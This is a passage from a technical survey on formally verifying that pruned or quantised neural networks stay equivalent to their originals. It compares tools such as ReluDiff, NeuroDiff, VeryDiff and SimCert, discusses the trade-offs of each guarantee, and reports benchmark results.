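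In experiments on a classifier with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, the combined method reported 195 images as robust in 36 minutes. With 19.4% removed, it reported none, because the widened ranges were too loose. If the software took its distances from S, as the theorem prescribes, the 195 results are not proofs about f, even if they are all correct.

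Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, group neurons by their ranges over the whole input region, computed with interval arithmetic. If a neuron's whole range lies within a chosen tolerance of a common value, the method deletes the neuron and adds its range, multiplied by its outgoing weights, to the biases of the next layer. Those biases become intervals, so the reduced network outputs a range that is certain to contain the original network's output for any input in the region. A property that holds for the entire range therefore holds for the original network on that region. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) relies on a similar containment argument.

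Ladner and Althoff tested this on MNIST classifiers with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons, letting each pixel change by up to 0.01. The reduced networks kept only 5% to 15% of the neurons on average, and all the sampled images could still be verified. They report that DeepAbstract keeps 80% to 90% when formal guarantees are required. The size of the reduction depends on the size of the input region. For a classifier with six layers of 200 ReLU neurons, the share of neurons kept rose from 29% to 56% when the permitted change per pixel rose from 0.001 to 0.005. Each reduced network is valid only for the region used to build it and for regions inside it, so a new image needs a new network.

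On D = [0, 1], the third neuron of the running example ranges from 0 to 0.1. Deleting it adds an interval from 0 to 1 to the output's bias, so the reduced network outputs the interval from x to x + 1, which contains f(x). Replacing the bias interval with its midpoint gives an ordinary network, g(x) = x + 0.5. Its error never exceeds 0.5 on D, half the maximum error of the earlier g that was exact on S. But the new network is wrong by exactly 0.5 on every input in S, and it sounds the alarm only at x = 1.

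## Proving that two networks agree on a whole region

Ladner and Althoff construct a reduced network and its guarantee together. More often, an engineer already has g, made by pruning or rounding f, and wants to know how much it differs from f on a region D. An equivalence verifier takes both networks as they are and tries to prove a stated relation between them on all of D.

### Close scores and equal classes

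Suppose that f and g have outputs f₁, f₂, ... and g₁, g₂, ..., one for each class. The networks are ε-equivalent on D if

|fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| ≤ ε for every output i and every x in D.

They are Top-1 equivalent on D if, for every x in D and every class k,

f_k(x) ≥ f_j(x) for all j implies g_k(x) ≥ g_j(x) for all j.

Any class with the highest score in f must also have the highest score in g, so if two classes tie for first in f, they must also tie for first in g.

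Neither relation implies the other. If f gives two classes the scores 0.51 and 0.49, and g gives them 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02, but the networks predict different classes. Multiplying every output of f by 100 leaves every predicted class the same but can change the scores by a large amount.

Close scores do guarantee the same class wherever f has a large enough margin, meaning the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. If f and g are ε-equivalent on D and the margin of f at x is more than 2ε, both networks choose the same class at x. To prove this, let k be the class f chooses and j any other class. Then

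g_k(x) ≥ f_k(x) − ε > f_j(x) + ε ≥ g_j(x).

The outer inequalities follow from ε-equivalence and the middle one from the margin. The factor of 2 is necessary because, with ε = 0.01, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 can both become 0.50.

The condition can be stricter than necessary. If compression raises every score by 0.3, then ε is at least 0.3, yet the predicted class never changes. A verifier can avoid this by bounding the change in f_k − f_j for each pair of classes. This requires adding a layer to the end of both networks to subtract the scores. The predicted class stays the same wherever f's top class leads every other class by more than compression changes that lead.

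### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether D contains a violation of ε-equivalence is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Teuber, Kern and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024). A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time and if every other problem with that property translates into it.

To show that a violation exists, it is enough to list which neurons of f and g are on. With that list fixed, both networks are linear. Linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether some input in D produces this pattern and violates the relation.

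The other half of the proof translates the logic problem 3-SAT into a pair of networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − q is the negation of q, and

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Adding these values over all clauses counts the satisfied ones, and a few more neurons rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. Teuber and colleagues use this construction to build a network f that always prefers the first class and a network g that prefers the second class exactly when the input satisfies the whole formula. The networks disagree somewhere if and only if the formula has a solution, so a fast test of Top-1 equivalence for all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

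Proving that no violation exists is therefore coNP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can settle every pair of networks in polynomial time.

Until recently, one could also argue that verification takes exponential time by citing the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT does. That argument no longer works, because OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation leaves P versus NP open and doesn't automatically make verifiers faster. Translating two networks into a 3-SAT formula can enlarge the problem enough to cancel the gain, and a running time can be less than exponential but still far more than polynomial.

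These results are about the hardest pairs of networks, and a network built from a logic puzzle has little in common with a trained classifier and its rounded copy. For a particular pair, the difficulty depends largely on how many neurons can switch on or off within D. If u neurons can switch, there are at most 2^u patterns to check. In the running example only the third neuron switches, at x = 0.9, so there are two patterns. The difference f(x) − g(x) is zero in the first and 10x − 9 in the second, and its maximum is 1. With a hundred switching neurons, there can be as many as 2^100 patterns, which is too many to check separately, so a verifier needs bounds that cover many patterns at once.

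### Joining the two networks

A verifier designed for single networks can compare f and g if they are first joined into one network that outputs their difference. The verifier then tries to prove that this difference stays between −ε and ε.

Bounds obtained this way are often much too wide. In the running example, interval arithmetic ignores that f and g share the input x and subtracts the range [0, 1] of g from the range [0, 2] of f. This gives [−1, 2] for f − g, whose true range is [0, 1].

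Some verifiers reduce this problem by carrying formulas in x through the network instead of plain numbers. Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the benefit by subtracting 2x from 2.1x for x between −1 and 1. Subtracting the ranges gives [−4.1, 4.1], whereas subtracting the formulas gives 0.1x, which has the correct range [−0.1, 0.1].

The benefit disappears when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, because no single linear formula then describes its output. The verifier ReluVal replaces the formula with numerical bounds. It bounds ReLU(2.1x) by [0, 2.1] and ReLU(2x) by [0, 2], so it bounds their difference by [−2, 2.1], although the true difference is between 0 and 0.1. DeepPoly encloses each ReLU between sloping lines, which is more accurate, but it allows for a separate error in each network. These errors add up when it subtracts the outputs, and later layers magnify them.

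Paulsen and colleagues tested how serious this is by joining a network to an exact copy of itself, so that the difference between the two outputs is zero for every input. ReluVal failed to prove even a small bound on this difference within several hours. DeepPoly cannot prove one however long it runs, because it doesn't split the region to improve its bounds.

### Following the difference through the layers

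Paulsen and colleagues' own tool, ReluDiff, performs differential verification by pairing each neuron of f with one in g and bounding the difference between them, layer by layer from the input. The two networks must have the same shape, so dummy neurons again replace any that pruning has removed. ReluDiff also computes an ordinary range for every neuron, because the rules for bounding the differences use those ranges.

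Each layer takes two steps. The first handles the weights and biases. Suppose that neuron i of the previous layer outputs uᵢ in f and vᵢ in g, and that its connection to the next neuron has weight wᵢ in f and wᵢ′ in g. With biases b and b′, the two weighted sums differ by

Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) + Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ′)vᵢ + (b − b′).

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the difference that arises in this layer. If g is a rounded copy of f, the factors wᵢ − wᵢ′ are tiny, so the added difference stays small even when the neurons' outputs are large. If g is an exact copy, every term is zero.

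In an example from the paper, a neuron has weights 1.9 and −2.1, which rounding changes to 2 and −2. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [4, 6] and [1, 5]. Both networks receive the same inputs, so the neuron's values differ only because of the rounding. The original value minus the rounded one is −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies between −1.1 and −0.5. Calculating the neuron's range separately in each network gives [−2.9, 9.3] and [−2, 10], and subtracting the second from the first gives a much wider range, [−12.9, 11.3].

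The second step applies the ReLU. Let s be the weighted sum in f and t the one in g. Each neuron may be on throughout D, off throughout D, or able to switch, which makes nine cases for the difference ReLU(s) − ReLU(t):

| | g's neuron always off | g's neuron always on | g's neuron can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f's neuron always off** | 0 | −t | −ReLU(t) |
| **f's neuron always on** | s | s − t | between 0 and s − t |
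| **f's neuron can switch** | ReLU(s) | between 0 and s − t | between 0 and s − t |

The three entries that give only a range hold because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart. In the rounding example, both neurons can switch, so the difference after the ReLU lies between −1.1 and 0. ReluDiff can sometimes tighten such a range using the neurons' own ranges.

In the running example, the first two neurons are the same in f and g, so they contribute nothing to f − g. The third neuron outputs between 0 and 0.1 in f and always 0 in g, so the difference between its outputs lies in [0, 0.1]. The output layer multiplies this difference by 10, which gives [0, 1], the exact range of f − g.

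When the bounds are too wide to prove the property, ReluDiff checks some sample inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it halves the region along one input coordinate and starts again on each half. To choose the coordinate, it multiplies the width of each coordinate's interval by a bound on how fast f − g changes with that coordinate, and picks the one with the largest product. It uses f − g because the coordinate with the most influence on one network's output, which a single-network verifier would split, may affect f and g almost equally. On one group of 42 ACAS Xu problems, ReluDiff examined about 66,000 subregions, while ReluVal examined more than 66 million on the joined networks.

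Across all their benchmarks, Paulsen and colleagues proved 745 of 842 properties with ReluDiff, 413 with ReluVal and 322 with DeepPoly. The compression was mild, since g was always f with its weights cut from 32 to 16 bits. Even so, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 cases on the largest network, a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden neurons, when every pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels out of 255.

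ReluDiff's experiments also checked only the score of the target label, so each of the 123 ACAS Xu proofs bounds one of the network's five scores. Proving that the advice stays the same wherever the margin exceeds 2ε would require a bound on all five.

### Sloping bounds

When a neuron can switch, ReluDiff usually replaces the formula for the difference with a constant range. This discards information about which inputs produce a large difference and which produce a small one, so the analysis of later layers can't use it. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) keeps more of this information.

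Let d = s − t be the difference before the ReLU, and suppose that it ranges from a negative number l to a positive number h. The difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and d, and therefore between two straight lines:

−l(d − h)/(h − l) ≤ ReLU(s) − ReLU(t) ≤ h(d − l)/(h − l).

The upper line rises from 0 at d = l to h at d = h, so it is never below 0 or d. The lower line rises from l to 0 and is never above either of them. For l = −0.4 and h = 0.4, the upper line is 0.5d + 0.2 and the lower line is 0.5d − 0.2. They are always 0.4 apart, half the width of the constant range [−0.4, 0.4], and they still depend on d, so later layers can cancel part of d.

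NeuroDiff can also introduce a new variable for the difference at a neuron. If one path through the network adds this variable and another subtracts it, the two contributions cancel, including any approximation error they contain. But each variable slows the calculation, and introducing one in a later layer removes references to earlier ones. NeuroDiff therefore limits their number and uses them first in the early layers, where errors have the most layers left to grow through.

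Paulsen and Wang demonstrate both ideas on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, rounding its weights to whole numbers. The table shows the smallest ε each method can prove without splitting the region.

| Method | ε |
|---|---|
| subtracting separate bounds for f and g | 21.83 |
| ReluDiff | 3.11 |
| sloping bounds | 1.97 |
| sloping bounds and new variables | 1.65 |

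On the ACAS Xu networks with 16-bit weights, they lowered ε from 0.05 to 0.01, which reduces the margin needed to guarantee the same advice from 0.1 to 0.02. According to their table, NeuroDiff proved 138 of 143 problems and an improved version of ReluDiff proved 91. (The text gives the difference as 53, but the table adds up to 47.)

The two ideas work much better together. On the largest digit classifier, with changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel, the improved ReluDiff bounded the difference by 3.80 on average without splitting. New variables alone reduced this bound to 3.77, sloping bounds alone reduced it to 2.39, and the combination reduced it to 1.30. That is still above the target of ε = 1, so a typical case of this size needs splitting.

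### Differential zonotopes

Teuber and colleagues carry the difference through the network in another form, called a zonotope. In their tool, VeryDiff, the value of each neuron is an expression

c + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + ... + aₙeₙ,

where each e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The range of the expression is c plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the a's. Neurons share the same unknowns, so the expressions record how they vary together. Weights and biases cause no approximation error, but a ReLU that can switch requires a new unknown.

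Suppose that f contains a neuron ReLU(x), where x lies between −1 and 1. Write x as e₁. The neuron's output is always between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, so VeryDiff represents it as

0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂,

where e₂ covers the error of using a straight line. If g contains the same neuron, its approximation gets an unknown of its own: 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 although the neurons are identical.

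VeryDiff therefore calculates a third zonotope, for the difference, alongside those for f and g. It starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. VeryDiff then passes it through each layer using the weight formula and the nine ReLU cases above. Here the difference is zero before the ReLU and remains zero after it.

When both neurons of a pair can switch and their difference can have either sign, VeryDiff also encloses the new difference between two lines. A zonotope requires the lines to be parallel, so they can be further apart than NeuroDiff's. But each approximation error keeps its own unknown, so it can cancel in any later layer.

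The third zonotope does not help in the running example. The third neuron of f becomes 0.005 + 0.05e₁ + 0.045e₂, whose range is [−0.09, 0.1], so the output difference lies in [−0.9, 1]. Subtracting the ordinary zonotopes of f and g gives the same result, because no pair has two neurons that both switch. The lower bound is also worse than ReluDiff's, because the straight-line approximation allows a ReLU's output to be slightly negative. Both tools can still prove ε = 1, the best possible value.

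If VeryDiff cannot rule out an output difference greater than ε, it halves the region along one coordinate and tries again. Repeated halving can make the bounds as accurate as necessary, but the tool could run forever on a pair of networks whose largest difference is exactly ε. Teuber and colleagues do not claim that their method is complete.

### Results on pruned networks

They tested VeryDiff on heavier compression than 16-bit weights. For the ACAS Xu networks, they made g by removing 5% to 30% of the neurons and set ε to 0.05. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, they removed 5% of the neurons and set ε to 1. The classifier's input regions allowed either a small change to every pixel (3 to 6 grey levels) or any change to 15 to 24 chosen pixels. Each tool had two minutes per problem, and a proof had to cover every output.

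| Tool | ACAS Xu: proofs | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | MNIST: proofs | MNIST: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| problems in total | 306 | 306 | 701 | 701 |

NNEquiv is built to compare networks, while α,β-CROWN and Marabou are general verifiers and ran on joined networks. Marabou reported 13 false counterexamples on problems for which all the other tools found proofs.

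VeryDiff settled all but three of the ACAS Xu problems and found counterexamples in slightly more than half of those it settled. In these cases, pruning had moved some score by more than 0.05 somewhere in the region. The proportion among all the original problems is higher, because Teuber and colleagues had already removed those in which the midpoint of the region was a counterexample.

On MNIST, VeryDiff proved twice as many problems as α,β-CROWN but found far fewer counterexamples than either α,β-CROWN or NNEquiv. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN finds more than VeryDiff because it attacks the networks, searching for bad inputs before it attempts a proof. If g is expected to be faulty, it therefore makes sense to run an attack first. VeryDiff left 287 of the 701 MNIST problems undecided, including at least 48 for which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample.

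On problems that both tools solved, the median speedup over α,β-CROWN was 15× for ACAS Xu and 517× for MNIST. The MNIST figure is probably too high, because α,β-CROWN was set to spend 80% of its time refining the bounds of individual neurons. All the tools ran on a single processor thread, but α,β-CROWN can also use graphics processors, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the tools would rank if each ran on the hardware that suits it.

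NeuroDiff bounds only one output, so its comparison with VeryDiff had to be separate. Adapted to the same task, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu problems to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 MNIST problems to NeuroDiff's 410. VeryDiff also found more counterexamples, 161 to 79 on ACAS Xu and 242 to 48 on MNIST.

How much of VeryDiff's success comes from tracking the difference? Teuber and colleagues switched the third zonotope off and simply subtracted the other two. The number of ACAS Xu proofs fell from 150 to 149, but the number of MNIST proofs fell from 352 to 23. (The counts of counterexamples in this comparison can't be right, because they exceed the number of problems.)

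The likely reason is the number of inputs. ACAS Xu networks have five, so a few rounds of halving shrink the region in every direction, and most neurons stop switching within it. MNIST networks have 784, so halving the range of one pixel changes very little, and the first set of bounds has to be nearly tight enough for the proof. If so, VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN must come mainly from fast calculation and splitting on ACAS Xu, but from tracking the difference between the two networks on MNIST.

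Retraining after pruning makes the problem harder because it changes the surviving weights, so each layer adds a larger new difference. Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from digit classifiers with up to 3,072 hidden neurons and retrained them. Out of 3,200 problems, VeryDiff proved 484, found counterexamples for 310, and left three quarters undecided. Tracking the difference still helped a great deal, since VeryDiff proved only 106 without the third zonotope. In smaller classifiers, this advantage shrank when they had four hidden layers instead of two.

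### Why tracking does not help with Top-1 equivalence

To prove Top-1 equivalence, VeryDiff checks every pair of classes k and j. It uses linear programming to find the largest possible value of g_j − g_k on inputs where f_k is the highest score of f. If this value is not positive for any pair, g never scores another class above the one f ranks highest. Tight bounds on the difference between the networks would presumably make this easier.

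In the experiments, VeryDiff proved Top-1 equivalence slightly less often with the difference zonotope than without it. For the pruned digit classifiers, it succeeded on 885 of 1,199 problems with the zonotope and 895 without it. For the retrained ones, it succeeded on 1,401 of 2,400 with the zonotope and 1,433 without it. Computing the extra zonotope takes time that the tool could have spent splitting the region.

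The explanation is closely related to the condition on the margin. Suppose a verifier has proved that the lead of class k over class j changes by at most η between f and g. Top-1 equivalence says that if

f_k − f_j ≥ 0, then g_k − g_j ≥ 0.

From the first inequality and the bound on the change, all that follows is

g_k − g_j ≥ −η.

This is not enough when η is above zero. The second inequality would follow if the first were f_k − f_j ≥ m, with m at least η. Confidence-based equivalence introduces such a threshold by considering only inputs on which f is confident enough.

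Teuber and colleagues conclude that this limitation applies to differential verification with any kind of bound. That seems right for bounds that treat the change as an error of fixed size. A bound that shrinks to zero along with the lead would be strong enough, for example if every score of g were exactly 0.9 times the score of f. There is no reason to expect pruning or rounding to produce such a bound.

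Better bounds would solve only part of the problem. At a boundary between two classes of f, the two highest scores are equal, so Top-1 equivalence requires g to have a tie at exactly the same inputs. Almost any compression moves the boundary, and if the boundary passes through D, even a slight shift makes Top-1 equivalence false. The proofs VeryDiff found are presumably for regions where one class has the highest score throughout, and there an ordinary range for each network's scores is often enough.

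### Related verifiers from 2026

Two works from 2026 apply the same techniques to global robustness, the property that a network gives similar outputs for any two similar inputs. This reverses the compression problem by comparing two runs with identical weights but different inputs. The difference between the runs starts at the input, and the weights add no new difference. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts VeryDiff's zonotopes to this property.

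SABRE, the tool presented in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), picks a pair of corresponding neurons and splits the inputs by whether the difference between the two neurons before the ReLU is positive or negative. If the difference d is positive, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and d, which is a smaller region than the one between the two sloping lines. SABRE estimates which pair will improve the final bound most and splits on that pair first. On 817 problems, it solved more of them than methods that split on whether a single neuron is on or off.

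The method is still incomplete because knowing which of two sums is larger doesn't determine whether either neuron is on. Some uncertainty can therefore remain even after SABRE has split every pair. The bound between 0 and d holds whether the difference comes from the inputs or the weights, so the same kind of splitting should work for f and g. It might be especially useful for image classifiers, where halving the range of one pixel achieves little.

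Much larger models can be compared formally when their weights are the same. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether programs written in different software frameworks implement the same model, and finds the rules it needs during verification. Such a check can aim for exact equality, but pruning or rounding a network changes the function it computes, so a verifier has to bound the difference. SimCert (Li et al., 2026) does so for compressed networks, though its guarantee may cover only most of D.

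## What is given up to obtain a proof

A proof about a compressed network is usually limited in some way. It may cover only small regions, allow the outputs of f and g to differ in some respects, hold for most inputs instead of all, or concern networks far smaller than those in everyday use. Many results have several of these limitations.

### Smaller regions

Teuber and colleagues tested their digit classifiers on boxes drawn around 100 reference images. A proof for one box covers every image inside it and none outside it.

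If every pixel may change by 6 grey levels out of 255, each box holds about 10^−1041 of the volume of all possible images. Most possible images are noise that no scanner would produce, so a more useful measure is how often a newly written digit falls inside a box. This will hardly ever happen, because two people's sevens differ by far more than 6 grey levels wherever one has ink and the other has paper.

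For new images, the boxes are therefore a finite sample, and the bound for clean tests applies to them. Suppose someone draws 100 images at random and proves the property on the box around each. With 95% confidence, at most 2.95% of images from the same source have a box on which the property fails. A hundred clean tests on single images give the same percentage. The proofs establish more about each image than a test does, since no change within a proved box can break the property, even one chosen by an attacker, but they don't make the sample larger.

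This calculation requires randomly drawn images, but benchmark designers often choose theirs deliberately. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 200 problems about image classifiers. Its designers removed most images for which an attack found a counterexample, as well as those that a simple method could verify. Ranking tools by the share of the remaining problems they prove is useful, but that share doesn't estimate how often a random image would pass.

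In the running example, boxes of radius 0.05 around the nine points of S together cover the interval from 0.05 to 0.95, which is 90% of D. A verifier could prove that f and g agree about the alarm throughout these boxes, because f reaches only 1.45 there. The missed alarms begin just outside the boxes, at about 0.955.

Proofs can cover larger regions when a network has few inputs. The ACAS Xu regions are ranges of distances, angles and speeds, not small boxes around recorded encounters. Another benchmark in the 2025 competition, cersyve, uses controllers with two to six state variables and requires a proof over the entire bounded state space. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cersyve problems, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

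### A weaker relation

A large region is likely to contain a boundary between classes, so Top-1 equivalence usually fails on it. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose confidence-based equivalence, which requires g to choose the same class as f only where f is confident.

Many classifiers turn their scores z₁, ..., zₙ into confidences with the softmax function, which gives class k the confidence

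e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + ... + e^(zₙ)).

Under confidence-based equivalence, g must choose the same class as f on every input in D for which the highest confidence of f is at least c, where c is at least one half. A verifier based on linear bounds cannot use the softmax function directly, so Teuber and colleagues derive a condition on the scores. If f has confidence of at least c in class k, then

e^(z_k) ≥ c·(e^(z₁) + ... + e^(zₙ)).

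Subtracting c·e^(z_k) from both sides leaves (1 − c)·e^(z_k) on the left and c times the sum over the other classes on the right. Every term of that sum is positive, so for any single other class j

(1 − c)·e^(z_k) ≥ c·e^(z_j).

Taking logarithms gives

z_k − z_j ≥ ln(c/(1 − c)).

At c = 0.9, the top score must lead every other score by at least ln 9, or about 2.197. Because of this minimum lead, which Top-1 equivalence does not require, a verifier only has to prove that compression changes no lead by more than that amount.

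The same formula can be used to interpret bounds on ε. If f and g are ε-equivalent with ε = 1, the target for the digit classifiers, a lead can change by at most 2. For classifiers that use softmax, this guarantees that g chooses the same class as f wherever f has a confidence of at least 88.1%.

With more than two classes, some inputs meet the condition on the scores even though f's confidence is below c. If the top class leads each of four others by exactly 2.197, its confidence is 9/(9 + 4), or 69%. VeryDiff therefore checks more inputs than necessary. Its proofs remain valid, but it has to confirm that f's confidence was high enough on any counterexample it finds.

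Teuber and colleagues tested the relation on networks that classify particle jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Such networks could help filter the collider's data as it arrives, but they would have to be very small and fast. Teuber and colleagues made 40 compressed versions of four networks, which had 40 to 160 hidden neurons each, by removing 10% to 50% of the neurons and retraining briefly. They combined these versions with five box sizes, from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations of the inputs, and eight values of c, which gave 1,600 problems.

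VeryDiff proved 77 of these problems and α,β-CROWN proved 18. VeryDiff also found genuine counterexamples to 1,427 problems, or 89%. Some of these failures reflect poor compression. In 17 of the 40 compressed networks, accuracy fell from about 75% to below 57%, which is too low to be useful. But those 17 networks account for only 680 problems, so at least 747 of the other 920 (81%) have counterexamples.

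α,β-CROWN proved something about only ten of the networks. For seven of them, VeryDiff proved a stronger guarantee, with a lower c. For the other three, both tools succeeded only at c = 1 − 10⁻⁷. The top score of f must then lead every other by 16.1, and f must give all the other classes together a probability of at most one in ten million. Teuber and colleagues call this an "extremely limited guarantee".

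The results were better for networks that use seven measurements to tell two varieties of rice apart. With boxes of 0.5 to 3 standard deviations, VeryDiff found proofs for 236 of 640 problems on networks that were only pruned, and for 347 of 1,152 on networks that were also retrained.

If f never reaches confidence c on D, the guarantee holds whatever g does. This can happen in the running example if the alarm is treated as a classifier that gives "alarm" the score f(x) and "no alarm" a fixed score of 1.5. The two scores never differ by more than 1.5 on D, so f is never more than 82% confident. Confidence-based equivalence at c = 0.9 therefore holds, even though g misses every alarm. The equivalence fails only if c is about 0.62 or lower, because f is 62% confident in the alarm at x = 1.

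Even when the guarantee isn't empty, it leaves out the inputs on which compression is most likely to change the answer. Dutta and colleagues found that compressing a language model is more likely to change its answer when the original model's two best options are close. One defence of leaving these inputs out is that f is also more likely to be wrong on them, but this requires f to be well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Teuber and colleagues assume that f and its confidence are trustworthy.

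The condition also depends on the confidence of f, but the finished product normally runs only g, so it can't check whether the guarantee covers a particular input. A bound on the change in each lead would solve this. If no lead changes by more than η, then f and g agree wherever the top class of g leads by more than η, which can be checked from the scores of g alone.

### Most inputs instead of all

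Li and colleagues still require outputs to differ by at most ε, but only on a share γ of the region's volume. Their tool, SimCert, first follows the difference f − g through the layers, much as NeuroDiff does. This gives two linear functions of the input, one never above f − g and one never below it. SimCert then treats the input as random and computes upper bounds on the probability that the lower function falls below −ε and the probability that the upper one rises above ε. Subtracting both bounds from one gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of the region on which the outputs differ by at most ε.

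To limit these probabilities, SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. PROVEN, an earlier method for single networks, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only the range of the quantity. Bernstein's inequality also considers its variance. If t is the distance from the mean to the limit, R the length of the range, σ² the variance and M the largest possible deviation from the mean, the two bounds on the probability are

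exp(−2t²/R²) for Hoeffding and exp(−t²/(2σ² + 2Mt/3)) for Bernstein.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single input x, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The lower function is 0.09x − 0.45, the upper function is 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. The lower function has a mean of −0.45, so t = 0.05. It also has R = 0.18, σ² = 0.0027 and M = 0.09. The same calculation for the upper function gives t = 0.1.

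| Method | Lower function below −0.5 | Upper function above 0.5 | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | at most 0.857 | at most 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Bernstein | at most 0.743 | at most 0.021 | 0.236 |
| direct calculation | 0.222 | 0 | 0.778 |

The last row is not from the paper, but it follows from one line of algebra. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is less than −5/9, which is 22.2% of the interval. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from the inequality rather than the analysis of the networks. An exact calculation is much harder with thousands of inputs, so an inequality is a reasonable substitute there. The same two functions also prove that the outputs differ by at most 0.54 on every input, so giving up the guarantee on 22% of the interval lowers ε only from 0.54 to 0.5.

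Li and colleagues pruned a CIFAR-10 image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons. They let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary, kept the rest fixed, and looked for the largest box they could certify. Colour values ran from 0 to 1.

| Pruned | ε | Radius for all inputs (NeuroDiff) | Radius for 99.99% (Hoeffding) | Radius for 99.99% (SimCert) | SimCert's gain over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
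| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 | 20.0% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 | 16.8% |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 | 19.3% |

(The paper's text gives the minimum gain as 15.7%, which doesn't match its table.) Giving up 0.01% of the volume increases the radius by at most a fifth in these rows. The radius is larger at 15% pruning than at 10% because ε is larger too, so the rows don't show how pruning affects similarity. On MNIST, SimCert's largest improvement over Hoeffding's inequality, 64%, occurs at very low values of γ. At γ = 5%, for example, the guarantee would allow the networks to differ by more than ε on 95% of the box.

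SimCert also assumes that the inputs vary independently, which is rarely true of pixels. Suppose that f − g is proportional to the sum of 30 inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the inputs vary independently, positive and negative values mostly cancel, and the absolute value of the sum exceeds half its maximum only about a millionth of the time. If the inputs are pixels that brighten and darken together, they never cancel, and the absolute value exceeds half its maximum half of the time.

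Even if the inputs are independent, the share of the box's volume that the guarantee covers can differ from the share of cases it covers in use. Suppose each of the 30 inputs stays within one half of its permitted range in practice. The combinations that occur then occupy 2⁻³⁰ of the box, about a billionth of its volume, and could all lie within the 0.01% that the guarantee leaves out.

Sampling can give a similar guarantee more easily. If 30,000 uniform samples from the box show no difference above ε, then with 95% confidence such differences occupy at most 0.01% of its volume. SimCert's calculation has the advantage of avoiding that 5% risk of error. But sampling works for networks of any size, doesn't require independent inputs, and can use real inputs instead of uniform ones. Testing is therefore often the better choice for someone willing to accept rare exceptions.

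### Smaller networks

The verification competition shows what general-purpose tools can handle, although most of its problems concern the robustness of a single network rather than the difference between two. The table gives the 2025 results for α,β-CROWN, the winner. "Settled" means the tool found either a proof or a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Input region | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
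| controllers (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | whole state space, 2–6 variables | 12 of 12 |
| sentence classifiers | 4,000 | boxes in 30 dimensions | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of 5 flight variables | 186 of 186 |
| vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 colour values, each changed by up to 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | small changes to 3,072 colour values | 129 of 200 |
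| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | small changes to 9,408 colour values | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 of 18 |

Another tool, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. Kaulen and colleagues counted 19 of these proofs as wrong when they accepted counterexamples that violated the property to within a rounding tolerance of 10⁻⁶. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

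The number of neurons that can switch is a better guide to how hard a network is to verify than the number of parameters. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all the VGG-16 problems.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, had to be simplified considerably for the vision benchmark. The benchmark's versions have only two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and replace one of the standard components. They were also trained to resist attacks. The resulting models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

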